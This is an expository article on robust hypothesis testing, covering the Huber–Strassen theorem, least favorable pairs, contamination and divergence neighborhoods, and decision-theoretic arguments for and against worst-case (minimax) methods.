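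Bednarski proved that the two sets are disjoint exactly when some event's lower probability under the second hypothesis exceeds its upper probability under the first. In the earlier example with three outcomes and ε = 0.1, outcome 3 is such an event, because its probability is at most 0.109 in the neighborhood of P₀ and at least 0.45 in that of P₁.

The least favorable pair need not be unique, but its likelihood ratio is. Rieder (2000) notes in *Neighborhoods as Nuisance Parameters?* that, for total variation, different least favorable pairs share the same likelihood ratio, with the same distribution under each hypothesis. They therefore lead to the same tests.

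### How the proof works

Suppose that a false alarm is t times as bad as a miss. The first step is to find the rejection region A with the smallest weighted sum of worst-case errors,

t·v₀(A) + v₁(Aᶜ),

where Aᶜ contains the outcomes outside A.

Next comes the proof that the best regions for different values of t can be chosen so that they nest. Let A be a best region for t, and B a best region for a larger weight s. Then

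[t·v₀(A) + v₁(Aᶜ)] + [s·v₀(B) + v₁(Bᶜ)]

is at least as large as

[t·v₀(A∪B) + v₁((A∪B)ᶜ)] + [s·v₀(A∩B) + v₁((A∩B)ᶜ)].

Because v₀ is two-alternating, the terms with weight t add up to no more in the second line than in the first. The same is true of the misses, because v₁ is two-alternating. The remaining weight, s − t, multiplies v₀(B) in the first line and v₀(A∩B) in the second, and v₀(A∩B) is at most v₀(B). The second total is therefore no larger than the first. Since A and B are best regions for their weights, it is also no smaller, so the two totals are equal. A∪B is therefore also a best region for t, and A∩B is also one for s. If the analyst always takes the largest best region, the region for s lies inside the region for t.

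Nested regions define a likelihood ratio. The value π(x) is the largest t whose region still contains the outcome x. For the three-outcome example, the calculation gives:

| Region in which the test decides for P₁ | Worst false alarm | Worst miss | Best for t |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | above 4.1 |
| Outcome 3 | 0.109 | 0.55 | 0.77 to 4.1 |
| Outcomes 2 and 3 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.52 to 0.77 |
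| All outcomes | 1 | 0 | below 0.52 |

Outcome 3 leaves the region at t = 4.1, outcome 2 at t = 0.77 and outcome 1 at t = 0.52. These values of t equal the clipped likelihood ratio at each outcome, although the calculation used only the upper probabilities.

The last step is to find a pair with this ratio. Because the regions are nested, two-alternation ensures that the first set has a member that gives each region its upper probability, and that the second set has a member that gives each region's complement its upper probability. The two distributions must also have a constant ratio on each layer of outcomes between one region and the next, so they divide the layer's probability in the same proportions. Bronevich (2011), in *The Description of Least Favorable Pairs in Huber-Strassen Theory, Finite Case*, shows how to do this with finitely many outcomes. Within a layer, v₀ sets an upper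 limit on the share that any group of outcomes can have, and v₁ sets a lower limit. The lower limit can't exceed the upper one for any group, because adding that group to the smaller region would then have improved the test, contrary to the choice of regions. Two-alternation then guarantees a distribution between the limits.

The proof fails for the two-coin set. Let the second hypothesis be that the coins are independent and each lands heads 70% of the time. With t = 1, "the first coin lands heads" and "the second coin lands heads" are both best regions, each with a weighted error of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Their union has a weighted error of 1.09 and their intersection 1.01, so neither is a best region.

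As a result, no member of the two-coin set is least favorable at every threshold. For t between 0.6 and 1.4, the member hardest to distinguish from the second hypothesis has p = ½ − 0.21/t, which is 0.20 at t = 0.7, 0.29 at t = 1 and 0.33 at t = 1.25. The worst dependence between the coins therefore changes with the relative weight given to the two errors.

### The most similar and least informative pair

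A least favorable pair is also the pair that is hardest to tell apart by every f-divergence. To see why, let e(t) be the smallest weighted error, t times the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of a miss, that any test between Q₀ and Q₁ can achieve. Without data, the best the analyst can do is always to choose the same hypothesis, which has a weighted error of t or 1, whichever is smaller. The difference min(1, t) − e(t) measures how much an observation helps. If f is twice differentiable, the f-divergence of Q₁ from Q₀ is a weighted total of these differences:

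∫₀^∞ f″(t)[min(1, t) − e(t)] dt.

The weights f″(t) are never negative because f is convex. A least favorable pair has the largest possible e(t) at every t, so it minimizes every such integral. Fauß and colleagues use this decomposition to show that three descriptions of the pair are equivalent: it has the highest error probabilities at every threshold, the largest weighted sum of errors for every weight, and the smallest f-divergence for every twice differentiable f. They find the weighted sum the easiest to work with.

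In the two-coin example, different members minimize different divergences. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the second hypothesis from the member is smallest at p = 0.29, the Hellinger distance at about 0.27, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction at 0.25. If a least favorable distribution existed, it would minimize all three.

The equivalence also makes the pair easier to compute, because minimizing a single suitable divergence finds it whenever it exists. With finitely many outcomes, this is a convex optimization problem, but the number of events that need a constraint grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

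Bednarski's *Binary Experiments, Minimax Tests and 2-Alternating Capacities* (1982) describes the pair in terms of information. In Lucien Le Cam's theory of experiments, a binary experiment is an observation that comes from one of two known distributions. One experiment is less informative than another if it never allows a smaller expected loss, for any decision and any prior probabilities of the two distributions. Two experiments often cannot be ranked this way, because each may be better for some decisions. Bednarski proved that if two-alternating capacities generate the two sets, there is a least informative experiment among those formed by taking one distribution from each set. The theorem on tests follows because a test is one kind of decision.

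### Random sets and unknown dependence

Two-alternating capacities arise from incomplete models as well as from neighborhoods. Kaido and Zhang (2019), in *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models*, study models that predict a set of possible outcomes without determining which will occur. In one example, two firms decide whether to enter a market. Under some conditions there is room for only one firm, and the theory does not determine which one will enter.

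The upper probability v(A) of an event A is then the probability that the predicted set contains at least one outcome in A. This capacity is always two-alternating. A predicted set that contains an outcome in A∩B contains outcomes in both A and B, and one that contains an outcome in A∪B contains an outcome in at least one of them. Each predicted set therefore contributes at least as much to v(A) + v(B) as to v(A∪B) + v(A∩B). A contamination neighborhood fits this description too. With probability 1−ε the predicted set is a single outcome drawn from P, and with probability ε it contains every outcome.

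In data from many markets, whatever decides which firm enters may vary from market to market and create any kind of dependence between markets. Kaido and Zhang proved that the least favorable distributions are still independent across markets if the underlying conditions are. They point out that this does not follow from the 1973 result for repeated observations, which assumed independent data. Their best test of whether one firm's presence lowers the other's profits compares the number of markets with one firm to the number with two, ignoring which firm is the single entrant.

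### The converse and how statisticians misread it

Huber and Strassen wrote that their condition, a two-alternating upper probability, was "in a certain sense also necessary". They proved this for finitely many outcomes. Suppose a set contains every distribution that stays within its upper probabilities. If a least favorable pair exists for testing the set against each single distribution P₁ outside it, the set's upper probability must be two-alternating.

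The converse assumes that a least favorable pair exists against every possible P₁, but an analyst usually has only one P₁ in mind. According to Augustin, later writers took the converse to mean that only sets defined by two-alternating capacities could have least favorable pairs, and for decades they studied no others. One of Augustin's examples is Lembcke (1988). *The Necessity of Strongly Subadditive Capacities for Neyman-Pearson Minimax Tests* extended the converse to infinite spaces, using "strongly subadditive" as another name for two-alternating.

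Whether the two-coin set has a least favorable member depends on P₁. It has none if, under P₁, the coins are independent and each lands heads 70% of the time. If only the first coin is biased in this way and the second is fair and independent of it, the member with independent fair coins (p = ¼) is least favorable at every threshold. The likelihood ratio is then 1.4 if the first coin lands heads and 0.6 if it lands tails, so the test depends only on the first coin, which has the same probability of heads under every member of the set.

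Augustin gives a more practical example, in which each hypothesis allows a range of means for a normal distribution with known spread. Suppose the mean lies between −0.5 and 0 under the first hypothesis and between 1 and 1.5 under the second. The upper probabilities of these sets are not two-alternating. Even so, the normal distributions with means 0 and 1 form a least favorable pair, because higher readings always favor the second hypothesis and 0 and 1 are the closest means the two hypotheses allow.

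Augustin also proved that the analyst can often account for contamination of such sets in two steps, by first finding the least favorable pair of uncontaminated distributions and then finding the least favorable pair for the neighborhoods around those two. In this example, the second step gives the clipped test for means of 0 and 1 from the previous section, so that test also protects against a first mean below 0 and a second mean above 1.

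### Contaminants that escape to infinity

For infinite spaces, the 1973 theorem requires a continuity condition. If a sequence of closed sets shrinks to a limit, their upper probabilities must converge to the upper probability of the limit. Contamination on the real line violates this condition. The sets of readings at or above 1, 2, 3 and so on shrink to the empty set, which has an upper probability of 0, but each set has an upper probability of at least ε because the contaminant can lie arbitrarily far out. The general theorem therefore does not cover Huber's original problem with normal distributions, although his 1965 formulas had already solved it directly.

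The problem does not arise on a compact space, such as the closed interval from 0 to 1, because a decreasing sequence of closed sets there has an empty intersection only if the sets are eventually empty.

Bednarski partly solved this problem in 1981. The problem comes from the jump of f at zero, where even an event of nominal probability zero has upper probability ε. Bednarski replaced the part of f near zero with a straight line through the origin. The new capacity satisfies the continuity condition and leaves the best rejection regions unchanged. The method requires f to reach 1 before x does, so it covers total variation and combinations of contamination with total variation, but not contamination alone.

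Buja removed this restriction five years later by changing the notion of closeness between outcomes. A theorem by Kazimierz Kuratowski makes it possible to match the points of the real line one to one with those of a compact interval while keeping the same events. The matching leaves every event's probability unchanged but changes which sets are closed. For special capacities with a continuous f, the continuity condition can fail only when the limit is empty, and this case causes no difficulty on a compact space, so the Huber–Strassen theorem applies to all of them. Since the definition of these capacities does not involve closeness, Buja suspected that a proof could avoid it too, but a referee was skeptical.

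Special capacities also lead to similar tests. Bednarski proved, under mild conditions, that the least favorable likelihood ratio is a nondecreasing function of p₁/p₀, usually after clipping. If f is linear until it reaches 1, as it is for total variation, the least favorable ratio is proportional to the clipped p₁/p₀. Bednarski concluded that, at least for testing, convenience is a good reason to choose one of these neighborhoods over another. His examples included the trimming set, for which Vallinayagam and colleagues later gave explicit formulas.

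### Sets without a least favorable pair

Huber and Strassen noted in 1973 that all the neighborhoods then in common use had two-alternating upper probabilities. But a two-alternating upper probability does not by itself guarantee a least favorable pair. Rieder, citing a 1980 result by Lucien Birgé, reports that Hellinger balls have no least favorable pair in the sense of the theorem. *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2017) reports the same for sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

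The upper probability of an event A over any f-divergence ball around P depends only on P(A), and it is a concave function of P(A) because f-divergences are jointly convex in the two distributions. It is therefore two-alternating. But the theorem concerns the set of all distributions that stay within the upper probabilities, and most f-divergence balls are smaller than that set. For example, if the ball is centered on three equally likely outcomes and has Kullback–Leibler radius 0.1, the distribution (0.55, 0.31, 0.14) gives no event more than its upper probability but lies outside the ball, with a divergence of 0.13. Total variation is an exception, because its ball contains every distribution that its upper probabilities allow.

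An analyst could enlarge the ball to include all these distributions. The theorem would then supply a pair, but the larger set would weaken the guarantee. Alternatively, the analyst could keep the ball and fix the threshold in advance. For a single observation and one threshold, a minimax test between Kullback–Leibler balls exists, but it may have to decide some outcomes at random. *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* explains that multiplying the likelihood ratios of several observations discards the information in this randomization, so the product no longer gives a minimax test. *On the Equivalence of f-Divergence Balls and Density Bands in Robust Detection* (2018) notes that a solution for one observation extends to every sample size if it does not depend on the threshold.

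Augustin proved a similar result for sets determined by their upper probabilities. Under a continuity condition, a pair that is least favorable for one chosen probability of a false alarm exists even without two-alternation. But no known theorem gives the pair for n observations from the pair for one, so the analyst may have to solve a much larger problem for each sample size.

Another reason a sequential test can lack a fixed least favorable pair is that the analyst also wants to limit the expected number of observations. *Minimax Optimal Sequential Hypothesis Tests for Markov Processes* (2018) shows that the least favorable distributions then depend on the data so far. They prolong the test by shifting the evidence away from whichever stopping limit is closer.

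## Why optimize against the worst model in the set

An analyst can accept the Huber–Strassen theorem and still see no reason to care about the worst case. The argument for caring has four premises:

1. The nominal model is only approximately right.
2. The available data do not allow the analyst to estimate the deviation well.
3. The analyst has no good grounds for assigning probabilities to the possible deviations.
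4. A guarantee over the whole set is worth a small loss of performance if the nominal model is exactly right.

Hampel's figures on gross errors support the first premise, and few statisticians dispute it. Statisticians do disagree about what to do next, and most who favor an alternative to the minimax approach reject one of the other premises.

### Repairing the model or the data

If the nominal model is wrong, the analyst could enlarge it until it is right. This works when the form of the deviation is known. In Tukey's example, one extra parameter for the share of bad readings is enough.

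In a contamination neighborhood, the contaminating distribution H can have any form. Rieder examined what happens if the analyst treats the whole deviation as a nuisance parameter, an unknown that affects the data but is of no interest in itself. The standard method takes the score, which is the relative change in the density when the centre moves, removes every part that a change in the nuisance parameter could also produce, and estimates the centre from the remainder. Here nothing remains, because the deviations can produce any change in the density.

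Rieder therefore removed only what a deviation of limited size could produce. For contamination and total variation, the result is a clipped score, so clipping can arise without a minimax argument. But this score generally does not minimize worst-case mean squared error. For contamination, it limits the influence of readings on one side only.

Another option is to keep the model and delete the outliers. A common rule rejects readings more than three standard deviations from the mean, but a large outlier also inflates the standard deviation. No reading in a sample of n can lie more than (n−1)/√n sample standard deviations from the mean. With five readings the limit is 1.79, so the rule would keep a reading of 2,000 alongside four readings near 10. The rule cannot reject any reading in a sample smaller than 11.

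Measuring distance from the median, with a robust estimate of the spread, solves this problem, but the analyst is then already using robust estimators. The rule also counts a reading just inside the limit in full. If 5% of the readings lie just under three standard deviations above the median, the average of the remaining readings is off by about 0.155 standard deviations, compared with a worst bias of 0.088 for Huber's estimator. The *Short course on robust statistics* adds that cleaned data may not be normal either, because the analyst will have rejected some good readings and kept some bad ones.

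Deleting outliers works well when all the bad readings are far from the rest, and it draws attention to readings that may reveal a fault in the instrument or the model.

### Estimating the deviation

With a large enough sample, the analyst could identify the true distribution and use the best procedure for it. Huber was mainly concerned with deviations that the available samples are too small to reveal. *Infinitesimally Robust Estimation in General* quotes his 1997 statement that robustness should protect especially against deviations "near or below the limits of detectability". In Tukey's comparison, a share of wider readings just large enough to reverse the ranking raises the average number of readings more than three standard deviations from the centre from 2.7 per 1,000 under exact normality to 3.3.

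This concern also suggests how large the set should be. *Infinitesimally Robust Estimation in General* (2009) uses neighborhoods whose radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This rate follows from considering which deviations a test could detect, and it keeps the bias from contamination comparable to the random error. In his 1964 theory, Huber keeps the radius fixed and considers only the variance.

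Adaptive estimators of location try to learn the shape of the error distribution, assuming only that it is symmetric. In large samples they are as precise as the best estimator for the true shape, but Rieder shows that they can also have that estimator's weaknesses. If the good readings are normally distributed, an adaptive estimator comes to behave like the mean, and a very small share of one-sided gross errors can then shift it a long way.

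Fauß and colleagues accept that adaptive procedures are usually better when the unknown quantities are easy to estimate, but they recommend minimax tests when conditions change too fast for estimation or when the whole shape of a distribution is uncertain. They also warn that a test that is optimal in the limit of infinite data may perform poorly on an actual sample. Estimation succeeded when Saha and Ramdas simulated their adaptive test, but the simulation had only four possible outcomes to learn about. The second premise therefore depends on the problem, and it is most plausible when there are many possible outcomes and little data.

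### Averaging over the deviations

A Bayesian can reject the third premise and assign probabilities to the deviations. The simplest way is to replace the normal distribution with one that has heavier tails, such as Student's t distribution. If the t distribution has three degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, a reading at distance x from the estimate pulls the estimate towards it with strength 4x/(3 + x²). The pull is strongest at a distance of 1.7 and then fades towards zero. For the readings 9.2, 9.8, 10.1, 10.7 and 20, the most probable centre under this model is 10.04, compared with Huber's estimate of 10.3. If the last reading were 2,000, the t model would give 9.95, the average of the other four.

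The large-sample variances, multiplied by n, show the advantages and disadvantages when the good readings are normal and the contamination is symmetric:

| | No bad readings | 5% very far out | 5% at the most harmful distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber's estimator (k = 1.40) | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Student's t model | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.31 |

The t model does better against absurd readings and worse against bad readings about 2.2 standard deviations from the centre. Someone who expects mostly absurd readings has a good reason to prefer it.

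A hierarchical prior goes further by assigning probabilities to both the share of bad readings and the shape of their distribution. Statisticians can then infer from the data that the contamination is heavy or one-sided. But two or three bad readings provide little information about their distribution, so the result depends on the prior. Defenders of the minimax approach object that nobody has evidence for such a prior. A Bayesian can reply that choosing P and ε also takes judgment.

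Tempering keeps the nominal model but gives the data less weight. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under each value of the unknown. A tempered posterior first raises the likelihood to a power ζ between 0 and 1. One reason to do this comes from coarsened posteriors, which condition on the nominal model producing data close to the observed data, rather than identical to them. If "close" means that the relative entropy is below an exponentially distributed tolerance, the coarsened posterior is approximately a tempered posterior with ζ = α/(α + n), where n is the number of observations and the analyst chooses α.

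For normal readings with standard deviation 1 and a flat prior, the tempered posterior is centred on the mean and has variance

1/(ζn) = 1/n + 1/α.

Suppose an instrument adds 0.1 to each of 10,000 readings. The ordinary posterior has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the true value lies ten standard deviations from its centre. With α = 100, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the true value is one standard deviation away. Huber's estimator does not protect against this error, because it also shifts by 0.1.

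Tempering doesn't protect against gross errors, because it leaves the centre of the posterior unchanged. If one of the five readings is 2,000, the posterior is still centred on their mean, 408. Generalized posteriors avoid this by replacing the negative log likelihood with another loss. With Huber's loss, a flat prior and k = 1.4, the posterior peaks at 10.3. The analyst must still choose α or the loss, which is no easier than choosing ε.

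### Local sensitivity and regret

The fourth premise accepts a premium, which for Huber's estimator at ε = 0.05 is about 5% more readings. Hampel's alternative avoids specifying a neighborhood. The influence function of an estimator T at the nominal model P is

IF(x) = lim (T((1−ε)P + εδₓ) − T(P))/ε as ε → 0,

where δₓ puts all its probability on x. It describes how strongly a tiny share of readings at x moves the estimate. For the mean it is x, which has no limit. For an M-estimator it is ψ(x)/E[ψ′], so Huber's estimator with k = 1.4 never exceeds about 1.67, and the median never exceeds 1.25.

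Influence functions are easy to compute for models with many parameters, where the minimax problem may have no known solution. They also show which observations matter most. But they describe only very small contamination. At 5% contamination, the influence function predicts a worst bias of 0.063 for the median, close to the true 0.066. At 20% it predicts 0.25 and the true value is 0.32; at 40% it predicts 0.50 and the true value is 0.97. Rieder criticizes the definition in the 1986 book by Hampel and colleagues as informal, because it leaves out neighborhoods and the distributions of the estimators.

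Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage suggested in 1954, keeps the set but changes the criterion. The regret of a procedure under a distribution is its loss minus the smallest loss that any available procedure has under the same distribution. Consider three acts whose payoffs depend on which of two models is true:

| | Payoff under A | Payoff under B |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 1 | 1 |
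| Act 3 | −20 | 12 |

If only acts 1 and 2 are available, an agent that maximizes its worst payoff chooses act 2, which gains 1 under B but gives up 9 under A compared with act 1. The largest regret is 1 for act 1 and 9 for act 2, so the minimax regret choice is act 1, which many people would find more sensible.

Once act 3 is available, the largest regrets become 12, 11 and 30, so minimax regret selects act 2. Adding an act that the agent does not choose has reversed the preference between acts 1 and 2. The ranking by worst payoffs never changes in this way. Nehring (2009) argues in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* that robust choice inherently depends on context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. On that view, the reversal is not automatically a mistake.

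In Huber's estimation problem, minimizing the largest regret gives the same estimator as minimizing the largest variance. The contaminating distribution H may consist of very narrow spikes at fixed distances from the centre, and someone who knew those distances could locate the centre almost exactly. The smallest possible variance is then nearly zero, so the regret nearly equals the variance. Narrow spikes can also reproduce the effect of any other contaminant on the variance of an M-estimator. The largest regret therefore equals the largest variance. Minimax regret gives a different estimator only if the analyst first excludes such contaminants.

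### The charge of pessimism

In his 1981 book, quoted in *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, Huber defended minimax procedures against the criticism, often made, that they are too pessimistic because they prepare for a worst case that may never occur. He argued that if robustness means insensitivity to small deviations, any measure of it must consider how much harm a small deviation can do. This argument justifies preparing only for the worst case within a small set of models. Huber also recalled that in the 1960s robust methods needed proofs of optimality to win acceptance, so the minimax criterion partly served to persuade other statisticians.

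Fauß and colleagues reply that the worst contamination in a hypothesis test, which makes the data look as if they came from the rival hypothesis, can easily occur in practice. In one of their examples, a defective sensor whose readings fluctuate around a small negative value could produce contamination close to this worst case.

Minimax design aims for adequate performance under every distribution in the set, and optimizing for the worst one is only a means to that. Minimax procedures often perform almost equally well throughout the set. Similarly, sensitivity under laboratory conditions matters little for a smoke detector that has to work for years in a dusty basement.

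Neither reply shows that guarding against the worst model always adds few errors when the data are clean. In the earlier example with 20 observations, clipping made errors on clean data about 15 times as likely. An analyst who was almost certain that the data were clean could reasonably choose not to clip.

Optimizing against the worst model is too pessimistic when the set is too large. Fauß and colleagues call this over-robustification. In their example, the two hypotheses are normal distributions with means −2 and 2 and standard deviation 2, and the true density may lie anywhere between 0.7 and 3 times the nominal one. The least favorable likelihood ratio is then 1 for every reading between about −1.46 and 1.46, so these readings don't help the test distinguish the hypotheses. They make up 35% of uncontaminated data under either hypothesis.

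With a single observation and a threshold of 1, the analyst must also decide what to do when the ratio equals the threshold. Keeping the first hypothesis in a tie gives a worst-case false alarm rate of about 12.5%, while rejecting it gives more than 50%. To get a rate in between, the analyst must decide ties at random. Larger samples reduce the problem because the sum of many log ratios is less concentrated on one value. Once the sets are large enough to share a distribution, the test is no better than a coin toss at any sample size.

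Fauß and colleagues treat a strong dependence on random decisions as a warning that the sets are too large. The analyst can check for this dependence before collecting any data.

### Axioms for the worst case

Decision theorists approach the same criterion through preferences. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that no single probability distribution can explain. Suppose one urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportion. Many people do not care which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the first urn. If they assigned probabilities to the colours in the second urn, their indifference would imply a probability of ½ for each, and the two urns would be equally good.

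Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proved that certain axioms lead to worst-case choice. An act assigns a lottery to every possible state of the world. The agent must be able to rank any two acts, and the ranking must be transitive and continuous. An act that is at least as good as another in every state must also be at least as good overall. Two further axioms concern mixtures of acts:

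- Certainty independence: mixing two acts in the same proportion with the same constant act does not change their ranking.
- Uncertainty aversion: a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either.

An agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed convex set of probability distributions. The set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all acts.

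The usual independence axiom of expected utility theory requires a preference between two acts to stay the same when both are mixed with any third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when the third act is constant, which makes room for hedging. Suppose an agent knows only that between 40 and 60 of the 100 balls in an urn are black and the rest are red. A bet that pays 1 on black has a lower expectation of 0.4, and so does the same bet on red. If a fair coin decides which bet applies, the chance of winning is exactly 0.5 whatever the urn contains. The agent therefore prefers the mixture to either bet, which the usual axiom forbids.

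Gilboa and Schmeidler note that their set can also represent the possible distributions in a statistical problem, in which case the axioms imply Wald's minimax criterion. However, their theorem does not determine the size of the set, since an agent with a single distribution satisfies the axioms, and so does one with an absurdly large set. The theorem therefore supports choosing by the worst case once a set is given, but it cannot show that the set should be Huber's.

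Each of the main axioms has critics. Orthodox Bayesians keep the full independence axiom, which reduces the set to one distribution. Others object to requiring the agent to rank any two acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Mark Kaplan holds that evidence sometimes requires a person to leave two options unranked. In the economist Truman Bewley's theory, an agent can do this, and prefers one act to another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. Among theories that allow a complete ranking, some drop uncertainty aversion, while the variational preferences of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini can violate certainty independence.

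The evidence from Ellsberg's urns is also disputed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people avoid the unknown urn because they have learned that whoever offers a bet may have manipulated the odds. An agent with ordinary probabilities who suspected this could make the same choices. Nehring agrees that the literature on ambiguity aversion has not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational, and proposes robustness as a better aim than avoiding ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites experiments in which the Ellsberg pattern was rarer than researchers usually assume.

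### Axioms that single out contamination

Ellsberg proposed a rule that is less extreme than looking only at the worst distribution. According to the *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms*, many people do not actually expect the worst, but act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. They maximize

ρ × (expected payoff under the best estimate) + (1−ρ) × (lowest expected payoff),

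where ρ expresses their confidence in the estimate. With ρ = 1−ε, this is the lower expectation over a contamination set, except that H must be among the distributions that the agent considers reasonable.

The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow. If the agent's best estimate is ⅓ for each colour and ρ = 0.75, a bet that pays 1 on red is worth 0.33 and the same bet on blue is worth 0.25. A bet on "blue or yellow" is worth 0.67, and one on "red or yellow" is worth 0.58. The agent therefore prefers red to blue but "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow", which is the pattern Ellsberg wanted to explain.

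Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination*, found axioms that, with ε fixed in advance, lead exactly to Huber's set, in which H is unrestricted. Under one axiom, no act is better than a lottery that gives the act's best outcome with probability 1−ε and its worst outcome with probability ε. Under another, roughly, the agent obeys the usual independence axiom once a share ε of an act's value has been set aside for its worst outcome. With ε = 0, the axioms reduce to those of expected utility. The axioms describe an agent that already reserves a fixed weight for the worst outcome, so they give no independent reason to reserve it.

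Kopylov (2009), in *Choice deferral and ambiguity aversion*, derives ε from the agent's choices. The model uses two rankings, one for choices the agent must make now and a "firm" one for choices it would make now even if it could wait for more information. The firm ranking reveals a set Δ of beliefs the agent might hold later. Under Kopylov's axioms, the agent evaluates acts by the worst case over the mixtures (1−ε)p + εq, where p is its current belief and q is any member of Δ. These axioms give Ellsberg's rule a foundation. The mixtures make up Huber's set only if Δ contains every distribution, in which case the agent would postpone any choice unless one act was at least as good as the other in every state.

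In Kopylov's model, ε measures aversion to ambiguity, whereas for Huber it is the share of bad observations. Kopylov cites a 1964 experiment by Becker and Brownson in which people gave the least favorable probabilities an average weight of 0.768, far above the 1–10% of gross errors that Hampel considered normal. Later experiments had mixed results.

*Neo-additive capacities and updating* (Eichberger, Grant and Lefort, 2009) starts instead from axioms about how preferences should change with new evidence. For agents that use a Choquet integral, these axioms lead to rules that combine expected utility with the best and worst outcomes. Contamination is the special case that gives the best outcome no extra weight, so the axioms do not by themselves require pessimism.

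## Whether one least favorable distribution can replace the set

The agent in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem holds a set of distributions and judges each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. A Bayesian can object that such an agent chooses as if it believed a single distribution, so the set is unnecessary.

### The case for a single distribution

For any distribution F, let H(F) be the smallest expected loss that the agent can achieve if F is true. If a decision problem has a saddle point (d\*, F\*), then for every other member F of the set

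H(F) ≤ L(d\*, F) ≤ L(d\*, F\*) = H(F\*).

So F\* is the member with the largest H. The agent could find this member first and then minimize its expected loss under it. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, call H a generalized entropy, because it equals Shannon's entropy when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the actual outcome. They also show that, with finitely many outcomes and acts, every closed convex set of distributions has a saddle point if the agent may choose at random.

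The objection therefore applies to credal sets in general as well as to Huber's. Someone who watched the agent make this one choice could explain it by a belief in F\*, which is a simpler explanation than a set of distributions.

Even for one decision, though, an agent who believes F\* may not choose the minimax act. In the earlier problem of guessing whether an event will happen, the minimax act is to guess by tossing a fair coin, and F\* gives the event a probability of ½. Every guess is equally good under F\*, so the agent may always guess "yes", which has a worst-case expected loss of 1 instead of ½. Grünwald and Dawid note that finding F\* in this problem does not help at all to find the minimax procedure. The difficulty disappears when every distribution has a unique best act, as it does when the agent states probabilities and is penalized by squared error.

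### The worst member depends on the loss

The objection also assumes that F\* stays the same from one decision to the next. In an example that Grünwald and Dawid work through, a quantity can be −1, 0 or 1, and the agent knows only its mean. If the mean is ½, the least favorable distributions for three common losses are:

| Task and loss | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State probabilities, squared error | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.583 |
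| State probabilities, logarithmic loss | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |
| Guess the value, loss of 1 if wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that took the last row as its belief would assign probability zero to −1. If its probabilities were then scored by logarithmic loss, its expected loss would be infinite under every other member of the set.

Contamination neighborhoods do better here. Suppose the nominal model gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and ε is 0.1. The distribution (0.54, 0.27, 0.19) is least favorable for all three losses. Each of these losses treats the outcomes alike, so the problem is hardest when the distribution is close to uniform, and by the Huber–Strassen theorem one member of the neighborhood is closest to uniform by every f-divergence. But if the agent only has to guess whether the second outcome will occur, the least favorable distribution is (0.54, 0.37,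 0.09), because it brings the probability of that outcome as close to ½ as the neighborhood allows.

### Tests between two hypotheses

The objection is strongest for tests between two hypotheses. If two-alternating capacities bound both sets, one pair of distributions is least favorable for every threshold and sample size. Augustin calls such a pair globally least favorable, whereas a locally least favorable pair is least favorable only for a particular probability of a false alarm. An analyst who believed in the global pair would run the same tests as one who used the two sets.

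Most f-divergence balls have no global pair. Take the earlier Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.1 around three equally likely outcomes as the first hypothesis, and the known distribution (0.05, 0.25, 0.70) as the second. With a single observation, the worst member of the ball depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss:

| False alarm relative to a miss | Outcomes at which the test decides for the second hypothesis | Worst member of the ball |
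|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as bad | 3 | (0.224, 0.224, 0.552) |
| Half as bad | 2 and 3 | (0.138, 0.431, 0.431) |

The worst distribution in the ball gives as much probability as possible to the outcomes that cause a false alarm. The only distribution that could be worst in both cases is (0.138, 0.310, 0.552), which lies outside the ball.

Fauß and colleagues describe a partial remedy for f-divergence balls. For a single observation and a fixed threshold, the least favorable pair from two such balls is also least favorable for two density bands, whose limits are multiples of the nominal densities. For density bands, the same pair remains least favorable at every threshold and sample size, so the analyst can replace the balls with these bands. The guarantee then covers the bands, which generally don't contain exactly the same distributions as the balls, and starting from a different threshold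 gives different bands.

### Three or more hypotheses

With three hypotheses, even contamination neighborhoods generally have no fixed set of least favorable distributions. Fauß and colleagues illustrate this with three normal distributions that have a variance of 4 and centres 3 apart, each with 25% contamination. They measure how distinguishable the three are by

αD(P₁, P₀) + (1−α)D(P₂, P₀),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and α lies between 0 and 1. The three distributions that minimize this total change visibly with α, because the weight determines which of the pairs it is most important to make alike. In a test between two hypotheses there is only one pair to confuse, so the problem does not arise.

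A smaller example shows why making one pair more alike can make another less alike. Let

P₀ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), P₁ = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), P₂ = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8),

and suppose that only P₀ is contaminated, with ε = 0.1. Without contamination, P₀ is at a total variation distance of 0.70 from each of the others. If the contaminant always produces outcome 2, the distance to P₁ falls to 0.62, but the distance to P₂ rises to 0.71. If it always produces outcome 3, the two figures change places. Splitting it equally gives 0.66 for both. An analyst who mainly fears mistaking P₀ for P₁ therefore faces a different worst case from one who mainly fears mistaking it for P₂.

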